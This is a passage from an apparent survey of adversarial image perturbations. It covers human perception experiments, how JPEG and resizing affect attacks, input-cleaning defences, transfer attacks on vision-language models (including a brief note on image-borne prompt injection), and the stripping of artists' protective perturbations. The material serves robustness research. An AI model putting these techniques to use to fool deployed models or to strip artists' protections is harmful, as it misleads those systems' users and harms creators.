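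In tests by Göpfert and colleagues, people called an original image and its altered copy identical less often than pairs that really were identical. The paper's conclusion that people don't perceive the hidden changes as differences is therefore too strong. The tests are also weak evidence about whether people notice changes within the tight limits used in benchmarks, because the attack could change a pixel value by any amount.

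The L∞ and L2 norms depend only on how much each value changes, not on where the changes fall. Raising every value in a photograph by 8 levels makes it slightly brighter, which hardly anyone would notice. Raising half the values by 8 and lowering the rest, in a fine speckle, gives the same norms but shows up as grain in a clear sky. Norms can also exaggerate a difference. If neighbouring pixels in a detailed photograph typically differ by 20 levels, shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel produces an L2 change of about 30, ten times the usual ImageNet budget, yet the picture looks the same. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter argued in 2018 that closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike.

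Researchers have designed perceptual distances that match people's judgments better. A widely used one, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), compares the activity that two pictures produce in a trained network. At several layers, a program scales the activity at every position to the same length, subtracts one picture's activity from the other's, and takes a weighted average of the squared differences. The weights come from people's answers about which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. LPIPS therefore estimates how different two pictures look, not whether a person could detect the difference. It also depends on the kind of network that adversarial images fool, so an attacker could use that network's gradient to find changes that LPIPS underrates.

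Attacks on robust models often leave visible marks. Göpfert and colleagues point out that some defences work by forcing the attacker to make larger changes that people can see. The non-robust feature view suggests a further reason. An attacker who can't use faint patterns has to alter strong ones, which people also use.

### Brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether visible perturbations would push people towards the same wrong answer as the networks. Each of 38 people saw a photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random high-contrast patterns, and then pressed a button for one of two classes, such as cat or dog. With so little time, people make errors even on unaltered photographs, so a weak influence is easier to detect. The short exposure also limits the brain's feedback processing after its first pass over an image, a step most networks lack.

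They computed each perturbation on ten networks at once, because perturbations that fool many models are more likely to fool a new one. They also put a layer in front of each network that blurred the edges of the picture more than the centre, as the human eye does. When each pixel value could change by at most 32 levels, the perturbations fooled two other networks between 57% and 89% of the time.

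People might make more errors on these pictures because any strong pattern makes a picture harder to read. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. Flipping a perturbation leaves every norm the same, but the changes no longer line up with the picture. If the original weakened the outline of a cat's ears, the flipped version puts those changes near its feet. Flipped perturbations changed the two further networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

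People made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. The experiment used three pairs of classes, and most people were tested on more than one, giving 91 combinations of person and class pair. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of them. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report the same experiment again and give the average increase in error rate as 4 to 9 percentage points.

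The flipped control leaves open the possibility that an upright perturbation hides the most informative parts of the object, such as the ears, without making the cat look any more like a dog. When 50 people judged cats and dogs with no time limit, they misjudged 13.5% of the upright versions and 8.9% of the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hiding may account for part of the original effect.

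Elsayed and colleagues had included a test that avoids this problem. They perturbed a picture of, say, an aeroplane towards "dog" or "cat" by up to 40 levels and made people choose between those two labels. Both answers were wrong, so hiding the aeroplane couldn't favour either. People chose the attacker's label more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. The effect was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in the slowest third.

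### Choices without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the budget to between 2 and 16 levels. In each trial, people saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so people couldn't choose based on the object itself. The perturbations came from six networks, and the researchers optimised them to still work after random rotation, scaling and shifting, because people would be looking at different screens from different distances.

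They ran the test in three forms, each with about 390 people. The table gives the excess over the 50% expected from guessing, as a 95% confidence interval across all four budgets.

| The two versions of the photograph | People | Excess over 50% | Weakness of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 points | One version may only be sharper |
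| An object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points | The unmirrored version looks more distorted |
| An object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points | The question can seem like nonsense |

The third form is the most convincing. The researchers showed the same kinds of pairs, but sometimes asked which version was more like a cat and sometimes which was more like a truck. People's choices changed with the question, so they can't have been picking the version that looked cleaner or stranger. The effect grew with the budget but was already reliable at 2 levels out of 255, where people in this form chose the version the attack favoured 52% of the time.

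A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation decided some choices and the rest were coin tosses, it would have decided about 4% of the people's choices and 71% of the network's. Some people were probably not paying attention, which lowers their figure, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

People made relatively few errors when naming the object in a single altered picture, even when each pixel value could change by up to 16 levels. But the changes did affect which version of a picture people chose as more cat-like.

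In a separate experiment with 396 people, the researchers made two versions of the same photograph, both perturbed towards the same class. One version used convolutional networks, which apply small local filters, and the other used vision transformers. People chose the transformers' version as more like the target class 10 to 13 percentage points more often than guessing would give. The transformers' perturbations had more structure along the edges of objects, and people tended to favour the version with stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16. The transformers also relied slightly more on shape than the convolutional networks did, as people do. The results suggest that the influence comes from patterns in natural images that people and networks both respond to, rather than from a close resemblance between a network's layout and the brain.

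### Changing what people see

The perturbations in these experiments came from networks with ordinary training. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared them with perturbations from adversarially trained networks. The study used four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three trained against L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each altered picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine labels, such as dog, frog or crab. The researchers mixed in pictures of plain circles and triangles to measure how often people answered carelessly, and corrected the results for this.

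With an L2 budget of 30, perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3 changed about 90% of people's answers, while perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network changed hardly any. When perturbations of this size were targeted at a particular label, people chose that label about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the result doesn't depend on a very short glimpse, although the researchers didn't test unlimited viewing.

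Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph, a change with an L2 length of 30 shifts each value by about 20 of the 255 brightness levels. This is small compared with the distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is typically about 130, and Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people can withstand random noise of this length. But it is large by the standards of robustness research, at ten times the usual L2 budget for ImageNet and about five times the longest perturbation that an L∞ budget of 4/255 allows. Adversarial changes of this length are clearly visible and often look like parts of another animal.

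The effect begins at smaller budgets. With the same network, targeted perturbations succeeded more than 10% of the time once the budget passed about 9, or 6 levels per value. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows up to 12.2, so some people may already change their answers at sizes that researchers use in practice. If so, no model could both match people's labels and keep 100% robust accuracy.

It is debatable whether these pictures fool people at all. If nine out of ten people no longer say "dog", perhaps the picture no longer shows a dog, so it is hard to defend the usual assumption that the perturbation is too small to change the true class. It matters more that perturbations of the same length had very different effects depending on the network that produced them. People needed about twice as much change as a second robust network to reach the same error rate, so the match between people and robust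 networks was close but not exact.

### Guessing the machine's answer

People can sometimes work out which wrong label a machine gave to an adversarial image. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments, most with about 200 people. In seven of them, people guessed the machine's answer, and in the other they labelled the pictures themselves. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", which are abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently labels as an object. In the first experiment, people chose between the machine's label and a random one, and they picked the machine's label 74% of the time. In every experiment, most people did better than chance, and Zhou and Firestone conclude that human intuition is a reliable guide to a machine's errors.

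Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that counting the people who beat chance doesn't show how often they agreed with the machine. When people chose from 48 labels for 48 images, matching the machine on two images was enough to count as above chance, so about 45% of blindfolded people would have counted as agreeing. The table reports most of the experiments both ways.

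| Pictures | Choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | 8 images for one label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
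| Photographs with a small patch of noise | 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface texture | 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement also varied a lot between images. With 48 labels, it was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images, and a few others looked like the object named in their label, such as a pattern labelled "chainlink fence".

Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were guessing from colour and rough shape. One image contained a fluorescent orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano". When the other options were random, people chose the network's label for such images 49.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. When the other options were also things that might contain an orange curve, such as a lighter or a table lamp, agreement fell to 28.5%. The researchers picked these alternatives by eye to make the task hard, so the drop was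 to be expected. But the network had the same alternatives among its thousand labels and was still more than 99% confident in its choice.

The researchers made their own images for the last two experiments. When the images looked like static and were computed on a single network, people did no better than chance at picking the network's label. When the images fooled at least nine out of ten networks, people beat chance if the other labels were random, but did slightly worse than chance if the other labels were similar. People can therefore often pick up a colour or texture that suggests a group of possible objects, but they usually can't tell which one the network chose.

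Most of these images aren't small perturbations of photographs, so they provide little evidence about the panda. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They suggest the eye may be too coarse to pick up such changes, in which case people's failure to notice them is little evidence of how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when someone changes an object's colour or pose, changes that people can easily see.

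Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, made faint patterns in these perturbations easier to see. They computed perturbations for 200 photographs from 20 classes, using 270 networks and ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph per network. They then averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph and increased the contrast. People who saw only the result named the object in the photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

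The averaged perturbations were also much stronger attacks. With a change of about 5 levels per value, they reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, compared with 63.3% for perturbations from a single network. Averaging seems to remove noise specific to each network and keep a pattern that many of them share.

However, people recognised the original object, not the wrong class. These attacks were untargeted, and the averaged pattern looked like a negative of the object, so adding it to the photograph lowers the object's contrast. The result shows that perturbations alter features that people use, but not that people can see the pattern in the altered photograph, where it is much fainter.

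### Whether robust models agree with people

Gaziv's results might suggest that adversarial training gives a network human-like categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with pictures on which robust models disagree. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and took them two at a time. For each pair, they chose two classes, A and B, and searched for a picture that minimises

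−log p₁(A) − log p₂(B)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give. The loss is low only when one model is confident in A and the other in B. The search adjusted the inputs of an image generator instead of the pixels, so the pictures contain object-like shapes and are not small perturbations of anything.

This gave 1,008 pictures, and 60 people each chose between A and B for some of them, with ten people judging each picture. Each model agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of choices for the pictures designed to make it disagree with another model. The majority vote of the other nine people who saw a picture predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the models agreed with them only about half the time.

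The 50% figure is less damning than it looks. One of the two models favoured A and the other favoured B, so every human answer matched exactly one of them, and the average over the four models had to be 50%. The finding is that none of the four stood out as closer to people than the others. One could have, since in a simulation where people's choices followed one of the models, that model agreed with them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time.

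On pictures that were not designed to make the models disagree, which give a fairer measure, the same four models agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tried 17 other robust models, which agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between two people. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often.

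This is consistent with Gaziv and colleagues' results. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of natural photographs, and both groups tested images outside that range. Gaziv's group changed photographs by following one network's gradient, and people's answers tended to change with the network's, even at ten times the limit used in training. Reznik's group searched for pictures on which robust networks disagree, which is where their categories are least reliable. A robust network can therefore predict well which changes will affect people and still put the boundary between two classes in a different place than people do.

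### What each explanation predicts

The geometric theorems apply to people as well as networks, and the perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues found are consistent with them. But the theorems predict only that small changes to an image can cause errors. They don't explain why a perturbation towards "cat", computed on a network, should make people slightly more likely to say "cat".

The non-robust feature view predicts that perturbations will bias people in the same direction as models, as long as people are at least slightly sensitive to the same patterns. If people couldn't perceive those patterns at all, they would have chosen at random in the pair tests. At 2 levels, their choices were close to chance (52%), but the bias was consistent and grew with the budget. The pair tests therefore support the idea that perturbations contain real information about classes, and suggest that people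 perceive this information but give it very little weight.

Superposition is a claim about how networks store features, so we have to infer what it predicts for people. Perturbations that exploit accidental overlaps between one network's features shouldn't affect people, whose brains would have different overlaps. Perturbations that fool many networks might affect people, because they also change the features themselves. The results also fit this account, since perturbations from a single ordinary network had no targeted effect on people in Gaziv's test, and those from several networks had a small one in Veerabadran's. But the tests also differed in how small an effect they could detect. Asking people to choose between two versions of a photograph can reveal a bias of 2 points, while asking them to name the object from nine options probably can't.

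The human experiments favour the non-robust feature view over a purely geometric one, but they don't distinguish it from superposition. A more direct test would repeat the pair-choice experiments with perturbations like Nakkiran's, which fool one network and hardly any others. If people's choices stayed at 50% with those perturbations but shifted with ordinary ones of the same size, that would support the idea that some perturbations contain real patterns and others exploit only a network's own errors. If both kinds shifted people's choices equally, the link between transfer and real features would be in doubt.

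## What resizing and compression do to a perturbation

A photograph rarely reaches a model unchanged. A phone saves it as a JPEG, a website shrinks it, and the model's software usually resizes it again. These steps can change a pixel value by several brightness levels, about as much as an adversarial perturbation does. An attack that adds up tiny changes also works only if most of them keep their sign. It is therefore reasonable to expect ordinary handling to remove many perturbations. A defender might also remove them on purpose by processing each image before classification, which researchers call input cleaning. How well this works depends mostly on how fine the pattern is and how far the attack has pushed the image past the model's decision boundary.

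### JPEG step by step

JPEG makes files smaller by storing fine detail less precisely than broad areas of light and dark, because people are less likely to miss it. The encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value, Y, and two colour values, Cb and Cr:

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

Cb = 128 + 0.564 (B − Y)

Cr = 128 + 0.713 (R − Y)

JPEG then usually shrinks the two colour channels, Cb and Cr, by replacing each 2 × 2 group of pixels with its average. Suppose an attacker changes the blue values in a one-pixel chessboard pattern, raising them by 8 levels on the white squares and lowering them by 8 on the black squares. At each pixel, brightness (Y) changes by only 0.9 and Cb by 4.0. The Cb changes average to zero over every 2 × 2 group, so most of this perturbation disappears.

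Next, the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and subtracts 128 from each value. It describes the block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, ranging from a flat one to something close to a checkerboard. The weight of each pattern, its coefficient, is

F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ_x Σ_y f(x,y) cos((2x+1)uπ/16) cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

Here f(x,y) is the value at column x and row y, both counted from 0 to 7. The numbers u and v, also from 0 to 7, set how quickly the wave alternates across and down the block. C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 otherwise.

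Most of the remaining loss comes from quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, which the decoder multiplies by the same step size. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, the step size is 16 for the flat pattern, 11 for the slowest horizontal wave and 99 for the finest pattern. Widely used software uses this table at quality 50, halves the steps at quality 75 and multiplies them by five at quality 10, up to a limit of 255.

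### One pattern at two quality settings

If every pixel in a block is mid-grey, with a value of 128, and a checkerboard perturbation raises one pixel by 4 levels and lowers the next by 4, the formula gives a coefficient of about 26 for the finest pattern and less than 10 for every other. Compression at quality 50 divides the 26 by 99, giving 0.27, which rounds to zero. The other coefficients also round to zero, so the block comes back flat.

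Quality 75 strengthens the perturbation that the lower quality setting erases. The step for the finest pattern is now 50. The pattern's weight of 26 is just over half a step, so it rounds up to one full step, and the decoder restores it as 50, nearly twice the original weight. Pixels in the middle of the block now swing by about 12 levels in each direction instead of 4, while those in the corners barely change. The L2 length of the perturbation within the block grows from 32 to 50 brightness levels.

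The table gives the same calculation for other patterns on the same grey block.

| Perturbation | Largest coefficient | After quality 50 | After quality 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, ±3 levels | 19.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkerboard, ±4 levels | 26.3 | 0 | 50 |
| Checkerboard, ±8 levels | 52.5 | 99 | 50 |
| Smooth slope from about +4 at one side to −4 at the other | 22.6 | 22 | 24 |
| Every value raised by 4 levels | 32 | 32 | 32 |

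Even quality 50 doesn't erase a checkerboard of 8 levels, the usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10. The smooth patterns survive both settings almost unchanged because their quantization steps are small. At quality 10, the steps are 55 for the slope and 80 for the flat pattern, so both patterns would vanish too.

Blocks in real photographs have their own coefficients, and the encoder rounds the sum of the photograph's coefficient and the perturbation's. The same small change can therefore disappear in one block and raise a coefficient to the next whole step in another.

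### Shrinking a picture

A program can halve a picture's width and height by replacing each 2 × 2 group of pixels with its average. A checkerboard of ±4 levels raises two pixels and lowers two in each group, so the changes average to zero. If the attacker instead chooses the sign of each change at random, the averages are typically off by 2 levels, half the original change.

Smooth patterns survive resizing better than fine ones. Averaging two neighbouring pixels multiplies the amplitude of a horizontal wave by cos(π/λ), where λ is the wavelength in pixels. This factor is 0 for a wavelength of 2, 0.71 for 4, 0.92 for 8 and 0.995 for 32. A long wave therefore stays nearly as strong even after a large reduction in size, provided its wavelength is still several pixels in the smaller image.

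Not all software averages, however. Some programs skip most of the original pixels when they shrink a picture, and an attacker can exploit that.

Enlarging an image can also disrupt a perturbation. Widening it by one pixel shifts part of it by up to one pixel relative to the fixed grid on which the network applies its filters. A person can't see the shift, but a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel may have the opposite sign from the one the attacker intended.

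### Where perturbations lie in the spectrum

Whether resizing and compression remove real perturbations depends on how much of them is fine detail. A Fourier transform can measure this by describing a picture as a sum of waves, from broad gradients (low frequencies) to pixel-sized detail (high frequencies). In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues attacked every test image with projected gradient descent and took the Fourier transform of the difference between the altered image and the original.

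For a network with ordinary training, the perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies. Natural photographs are concentrated in the low frequencies, so fine detail makes up a far larger share of these perturbations than of a photograph. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were concentrated in the low frequencies, much like natural images. JPEG compression and shrinking should remove much of the perturbation made for the ordinary network and leave most of the one made for the adversarially trained network.

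An ordinary network may still be vulnerable once the fine detail has gone. Yin and colleagues also added single waves to CIFAR-10 images, one frequency at a time, and found the ordinary network highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some waves cut an ordinary network's accuracy to below 10%, although people could still recognise the pictures. These waves were much larger than a typical perturbation, but they weren't tailored to each image. Yin and colleagues conclude that an attacker could easily find errors by searching only the lower frequencies, and that no defence based on removing high frequencies should be expected to withstand the worst perturbations.

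They also trained and tested networks on filtered ImageNet pictures. A network that saw only fine detail, nearly invisible to people, still reached 50% accuracy, and one that saw only simple globs of colour reached 30%. Networks can therefore use both coarse and fine patterns that people don't, so a blur won't remove them all.

A compression setting that removes most perturbations made for one model may do little to those made for another, because models differ in the frequencies they respond to most. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) identified these frequencies by applying the Fourier transform to the gradient with respect to the input, and found that they depended on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

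### Attackers who did not expect cleaning

Early tests of input cleaning used perturbations that attackers had computed without accounting for later changes to the image. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) attacked the ImageNet classifier OverFeat with the one-step method and saved the results as JPEGs at quality 75. OverFeat's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 58%.

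| Change to each value | Accuracy before JPEG | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 23% | 48% |
| 5 levels | 11% | 26% |
| 10 levels | 9% | 17% |

JPEG reversed most of the damage from the smallest perturbation and little of the damage from the larger ones, as the checkerboard arithmetic suggests. At quality 75, a change of 1 level falls well below the rounding threshold for the finest pattern, and a change of 5 does not. Dziugaite and colleagues checked whether JPEG helps simply by adding noise. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each image with the smallest perturbation, shuffled them among the pixels and added them back. Accuracy fell to 7%, so it matters which changes JPEG makes, not only how large they are.

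*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the benefit of compression mainly to the loss of high frequencies. JPEG2000, a newer format, did better than JPEG, especially at high compression.

How far an attack goes past the decision boundary matters as much as the size of its changes. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested several simple ways of cleaning images against eleven attacks. One method reduces the number of possible values for each colour. For example, 4 bits per colour give 16 values, 17 levels apart. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and non-local means averages similar patches from across the picture. The table shows some of their results for an ImageNet classifier. The basic iterative method is closely related to projected gradient descent, and the Carlini–Wagner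 attack looks for the smallest change that gives a chosen wrong label.

| Cleaning | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, basic iterative method | Accuracy, Carlini–Wagner L2 attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 10% | 69.7% |
| 4 bits per colour | 5% | 4% | 84% | 68.0% |
| Median filter, 2 × 2 | 22% | 28% | 81% | 65.4% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 33% | 41% | 77% | 62.1% |
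| Non-local means | 10% | 25% | 87% | 65.4% |

The classifier had originally labelled all 100 attacked images correctly, so some figures are higher than the clean accuracy. Cleaning undid most of the Carlini–Wagner perturbations and few of the others, even though the iterative method changed each value by only about 1 level. The classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers was 76% for the Carlini–Wagner images and 99.7% for the iterative ones. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops soon after the label flips, so almost any disturbance can flip it back, while an attack that uses its full budget goes well past that point.

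Reducing the number of colour levels does little against the stronger attacks because, when pixel values are spread evenly, rounding preserves the average shift. With 16 values, a shift of 4 levels leaves about three quarters of the pixels at the same rounded value and moves the rest by 17 levels, so the average shift is still 4. For a model that simply adds up its inputs, the perturbation has about the same total effect, plus some noise from the rounding. Handwritten digits are different because nearly all their pixels are black or white, far from the rounding threshold. When Xu and colleagues reduced digits to pure black and white, accuracy under an L∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 0% to 100%. It stayed at 0% under a version that changes a few pixels completely.

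In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), Xie, Zhang and colleagues enlarged each 299 × 299 picture to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, then placed it at a random position in a black 331 × 331 frame. This gives 12,528 possible outcomes for each picture. They tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet pictures that all the networks classified correctly. It raised the accuracy of the Inception-v3 network from 0% to 96.9% under a Carlini–Wagner attack and from 0% to 98.3% under DeepFool, another search for the smallest change. Under a one-step attack that changed pixel values by up to 10 levels, accuracy rose only from 33.0% to 52.4%.

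Enlarging the picture by one pixel, from 330 to 331, was almost as effective, raising accuracy under DeepFool from 2.6% to 99.4%. But randomly changing only the brightness, which doesn't move the perturbation, also raised it to 79.4%. Much of the defense's success therefore came from how fragile these attacks were. The defense worked less well when the attacker computed perturbations over 21 sizes and positions at once. Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was then 62.9%.

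*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested defences against an attacker who knew everything about a ResNet-50 except that the pictures would be cleaned before classification. Without protection, the network got nearly all the attacked ImageNet pictures wrong. Averaging its answers over 30 random crops of each picture raised its accuracy to between 40% and 60%, compared with 76% on unaltered pictures. Two more elaborate methods gave 30% to 40%. One keeps a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the smoothest picture consistent with them. The other, quilting, rebuilds the picture from a library of a million 5 × 5 patches of unaltered photographs, so that none of the attacked pixels remain.

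Cleaning worked better when Guo and colleagues trained new networks on cleaned pictures. Perturbations computed on the original network then mostly failed, and quilting stopped 80% to 90% of them. JPEG compression and reduced colour depth were weak defences against perturbations computed on the new networks, while accuracy under the same attack was between 31% and 50% with cropping, rebuilding or quilting.

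At the time, these figures compared well with adversarial training. Under the DeepFool attack, a network trained on one-step adversarial images kept only 1.8% accuracy, against 35% to 45% for the three cleaning methods. Xie's group combined random resizing with an adversarially trained network and came second among 107 teams in a 2017 defence competition. However, none of these tests measured robust accuracy, because the attackers did not fully account for the cleaning.

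### JPEG and attacks on vision-language models

Attacks on vision-language models usually rely on transfer, because an attacker can't compute gradients on a commercial model. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) gives the success rates of one such attack on eight models, with and without JPEG compression.

| Model | Attack success without JPEG | Attack success with JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 99.6% | 74.4% |
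| LLaVA | 55.4% | 34.2% |
| InternVL3 | 41.2% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 39.0% | 26.0% |
| BLIP-2 | 38.6% | 27.4% |
| Kimi-VL | 33.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 12.4% | 8.8% |

JPEG compression removed between a quarter and a half of the attack's successes, much less than the near-total recovery Xie's group reported for DeepFool. One reason may be that the perturbations most easily lost are those specific to one network, which don't transfer. Even after DiffPure, a stronger cleaning method that adds noise and then uses an image generator to remove it, the attack still succeeded 54.0% of the time on OpenFlamingo.

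Two other papers report how often attacks still succeed after JPEG compression. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), an attack called M-Attack succeeded 38% of the time on average over four models. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model follow instructions hidden in a perturbation. JPEG consistently weakened it, to success rates of about 6% to 25%.

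Stronger changes can survive much harsher compression. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested an attack on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. The attack alters the scene with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and has no small limit on how much it can change the pixels. After JPEG compression at quality 10, it still succeeded in 90% of trials on one robot model and 100% on another. Without an attack, the two models failed in 23% and 14% of trials. Reducing the colour depth or adding noise left the attack's success rate at 98% or more. The JPEG results are to be expected, because even the coarsest rounding steps preserve the large shapes in a picture.

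### What cleaning costs

Cleaning an image also removes information the model could have used. The 3 × 3 median filter that did best against one-step attacks in Xu's table lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy on clean images by 7.6 points. In Guo's last test, the retrained networks had a clean accuracy of 65% to 70%, compared with 76% for the original. Random resizing lowered clean accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.7 points, perhaps because networks are usually trained on pictures at many scales.

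JPEG compression alone affects the large vision models that many systems now depend on. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied versions of CLIP and of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million unlabelled pictures. These models turn each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use to classify the picture or estimate depth. The researchers saved each picture at several JPEG qualities, computed the embeddings and found the smallest ball that contains them all. Every embedding has a length of 1, so the ball's radius can't exceed 1, and a radius of zero would mean that JPEG didn't change the embedding.

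On ImageNet, the average radius was 0.084 for a large CLIP model and 0.038 for a DINOv2 model of the same size. At a radius of 0.084, a picture's embeddings are at most about 10° apart. That is enough to change some answers, and accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. The table compares the accuracy losses with those Yin and colleagues measured for ordinary classifiers. Both groups averaged over several compression strengths, but not the same ones.

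| Model | Pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after JPEG | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no further training | ImageNet | 68.4% | 65.1% | Liu and colleagues |
| CLIP, no further training | Food101 (photographs of dishes) | 92.0% | 87.4% | Liu and colleagues |
| DINOv2 with a trained classifier | ImageNet | 86.6% | 84.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| DINOv2 with a trained classifier | Food101 | 94.1% | 91.2% | Liu and colleagues |
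| Ordinary network | ImageNet | 76.2% | 66.3% | Yin and colleagues |
| Ordinary network | CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 80.1% | Yin and colleagues |
| Adversarially trained network | CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 85.4% | Yin and colleagues |

The last two rows are what the non-robust feature view predicts. The ordinary network lost 16 points and the adversarially trained one lost 2.

However, an ordinary network may also do badly on compressed pictures because features such as visible block edges are unfamiliar to it, and not because the pictures contain less evidence. Liu's group fine-tuned CLIP on 20,000 pictures to move the embedding of each compressed picture closer to that of the original. The embeddings became more stable, and accuracy on unaltered pictures hardly changed. At least some of the shift in CLIP's embeddings therefore comes from unfamiliarity, which a little training can correct. The retrained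 networks in Guo's experiments had seen cleaned pictures throughout training, so their remaining loss of accuracy on unattacked pictures is better evidence that cleaning removes useful patterns.

### Perturbations meant to protect pictures

Artists and photographers use the same kind of perturbation to protect their work. An image generator trained on a few dozen works by one painter can learn to imitate the painter's style. Tools such as Glaze add a perturbation to a picture before the artist publishes it, so that a generator trained on it learns a different style. In this case the imitator wants to remove the perturbation, and any ordinary processing that removes it defeats the protection.

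Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). They applied three tools, Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, to works by several artists, processed the protected pictures with simple existing methods, and trained a generator on the results. The most effective method added a little noise and then enlarged the picture with a generator built for enlarging images. People compared the imitations with ones made from unprotected pictures, and the researchers concluded that an imitator could easily bypass all three protections.

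Artists are in a weaker position than attackers on a classifier. They have to choose the perturbation before they publish, and can't change copies that people have already downloaded. An imitator can wait for better cleaning tools, try several and keep the result that looks best. Losing detail also matters less to an imitator, because an image generator can fill in plausible new detail and the picture only has to show the style.

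In 2025, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues introduced LightShed, a network trained to recognise the perturbations added by protective tools and subtract them from the picture. It detected nearly all pictures treated with Nightshade, a tool intended to spoil the training of image generators. Some newer protective methods edit the picture with a diffusion model instead of laying fine noise over it. The robot experiments suggest that such changes can survive routine compression. It is harder for them to survive when an imitator passes the whole picture through another image generator, because the generator redraws coarse shapes as well as fine detail.

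## Whether cleaning the image works against an attacker who expects it

In most early tests of compression, resizing and quilting, the attacker knew nothing about the cleaning step. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in use. Some researchers argue that cleaning still makes attacks harder in practice, because real attackers rarely know what happens to a picture before it reaches the model. Others argue that cleaning mostly conceals the model's weakness, because harmful perturbations still exist and a standard attack misses them only because cleaning has distorted the gradient it follows. The two positions are compatible, since the first is about attackers who don't know the defence, while robust accuracy concerns an attacker who knows everything.

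### How cleaning hides the slope

An attacker using projected gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes when a colour value changes slightly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design denies the attacker this information. Rounding, randomness and long computations can all hide it.

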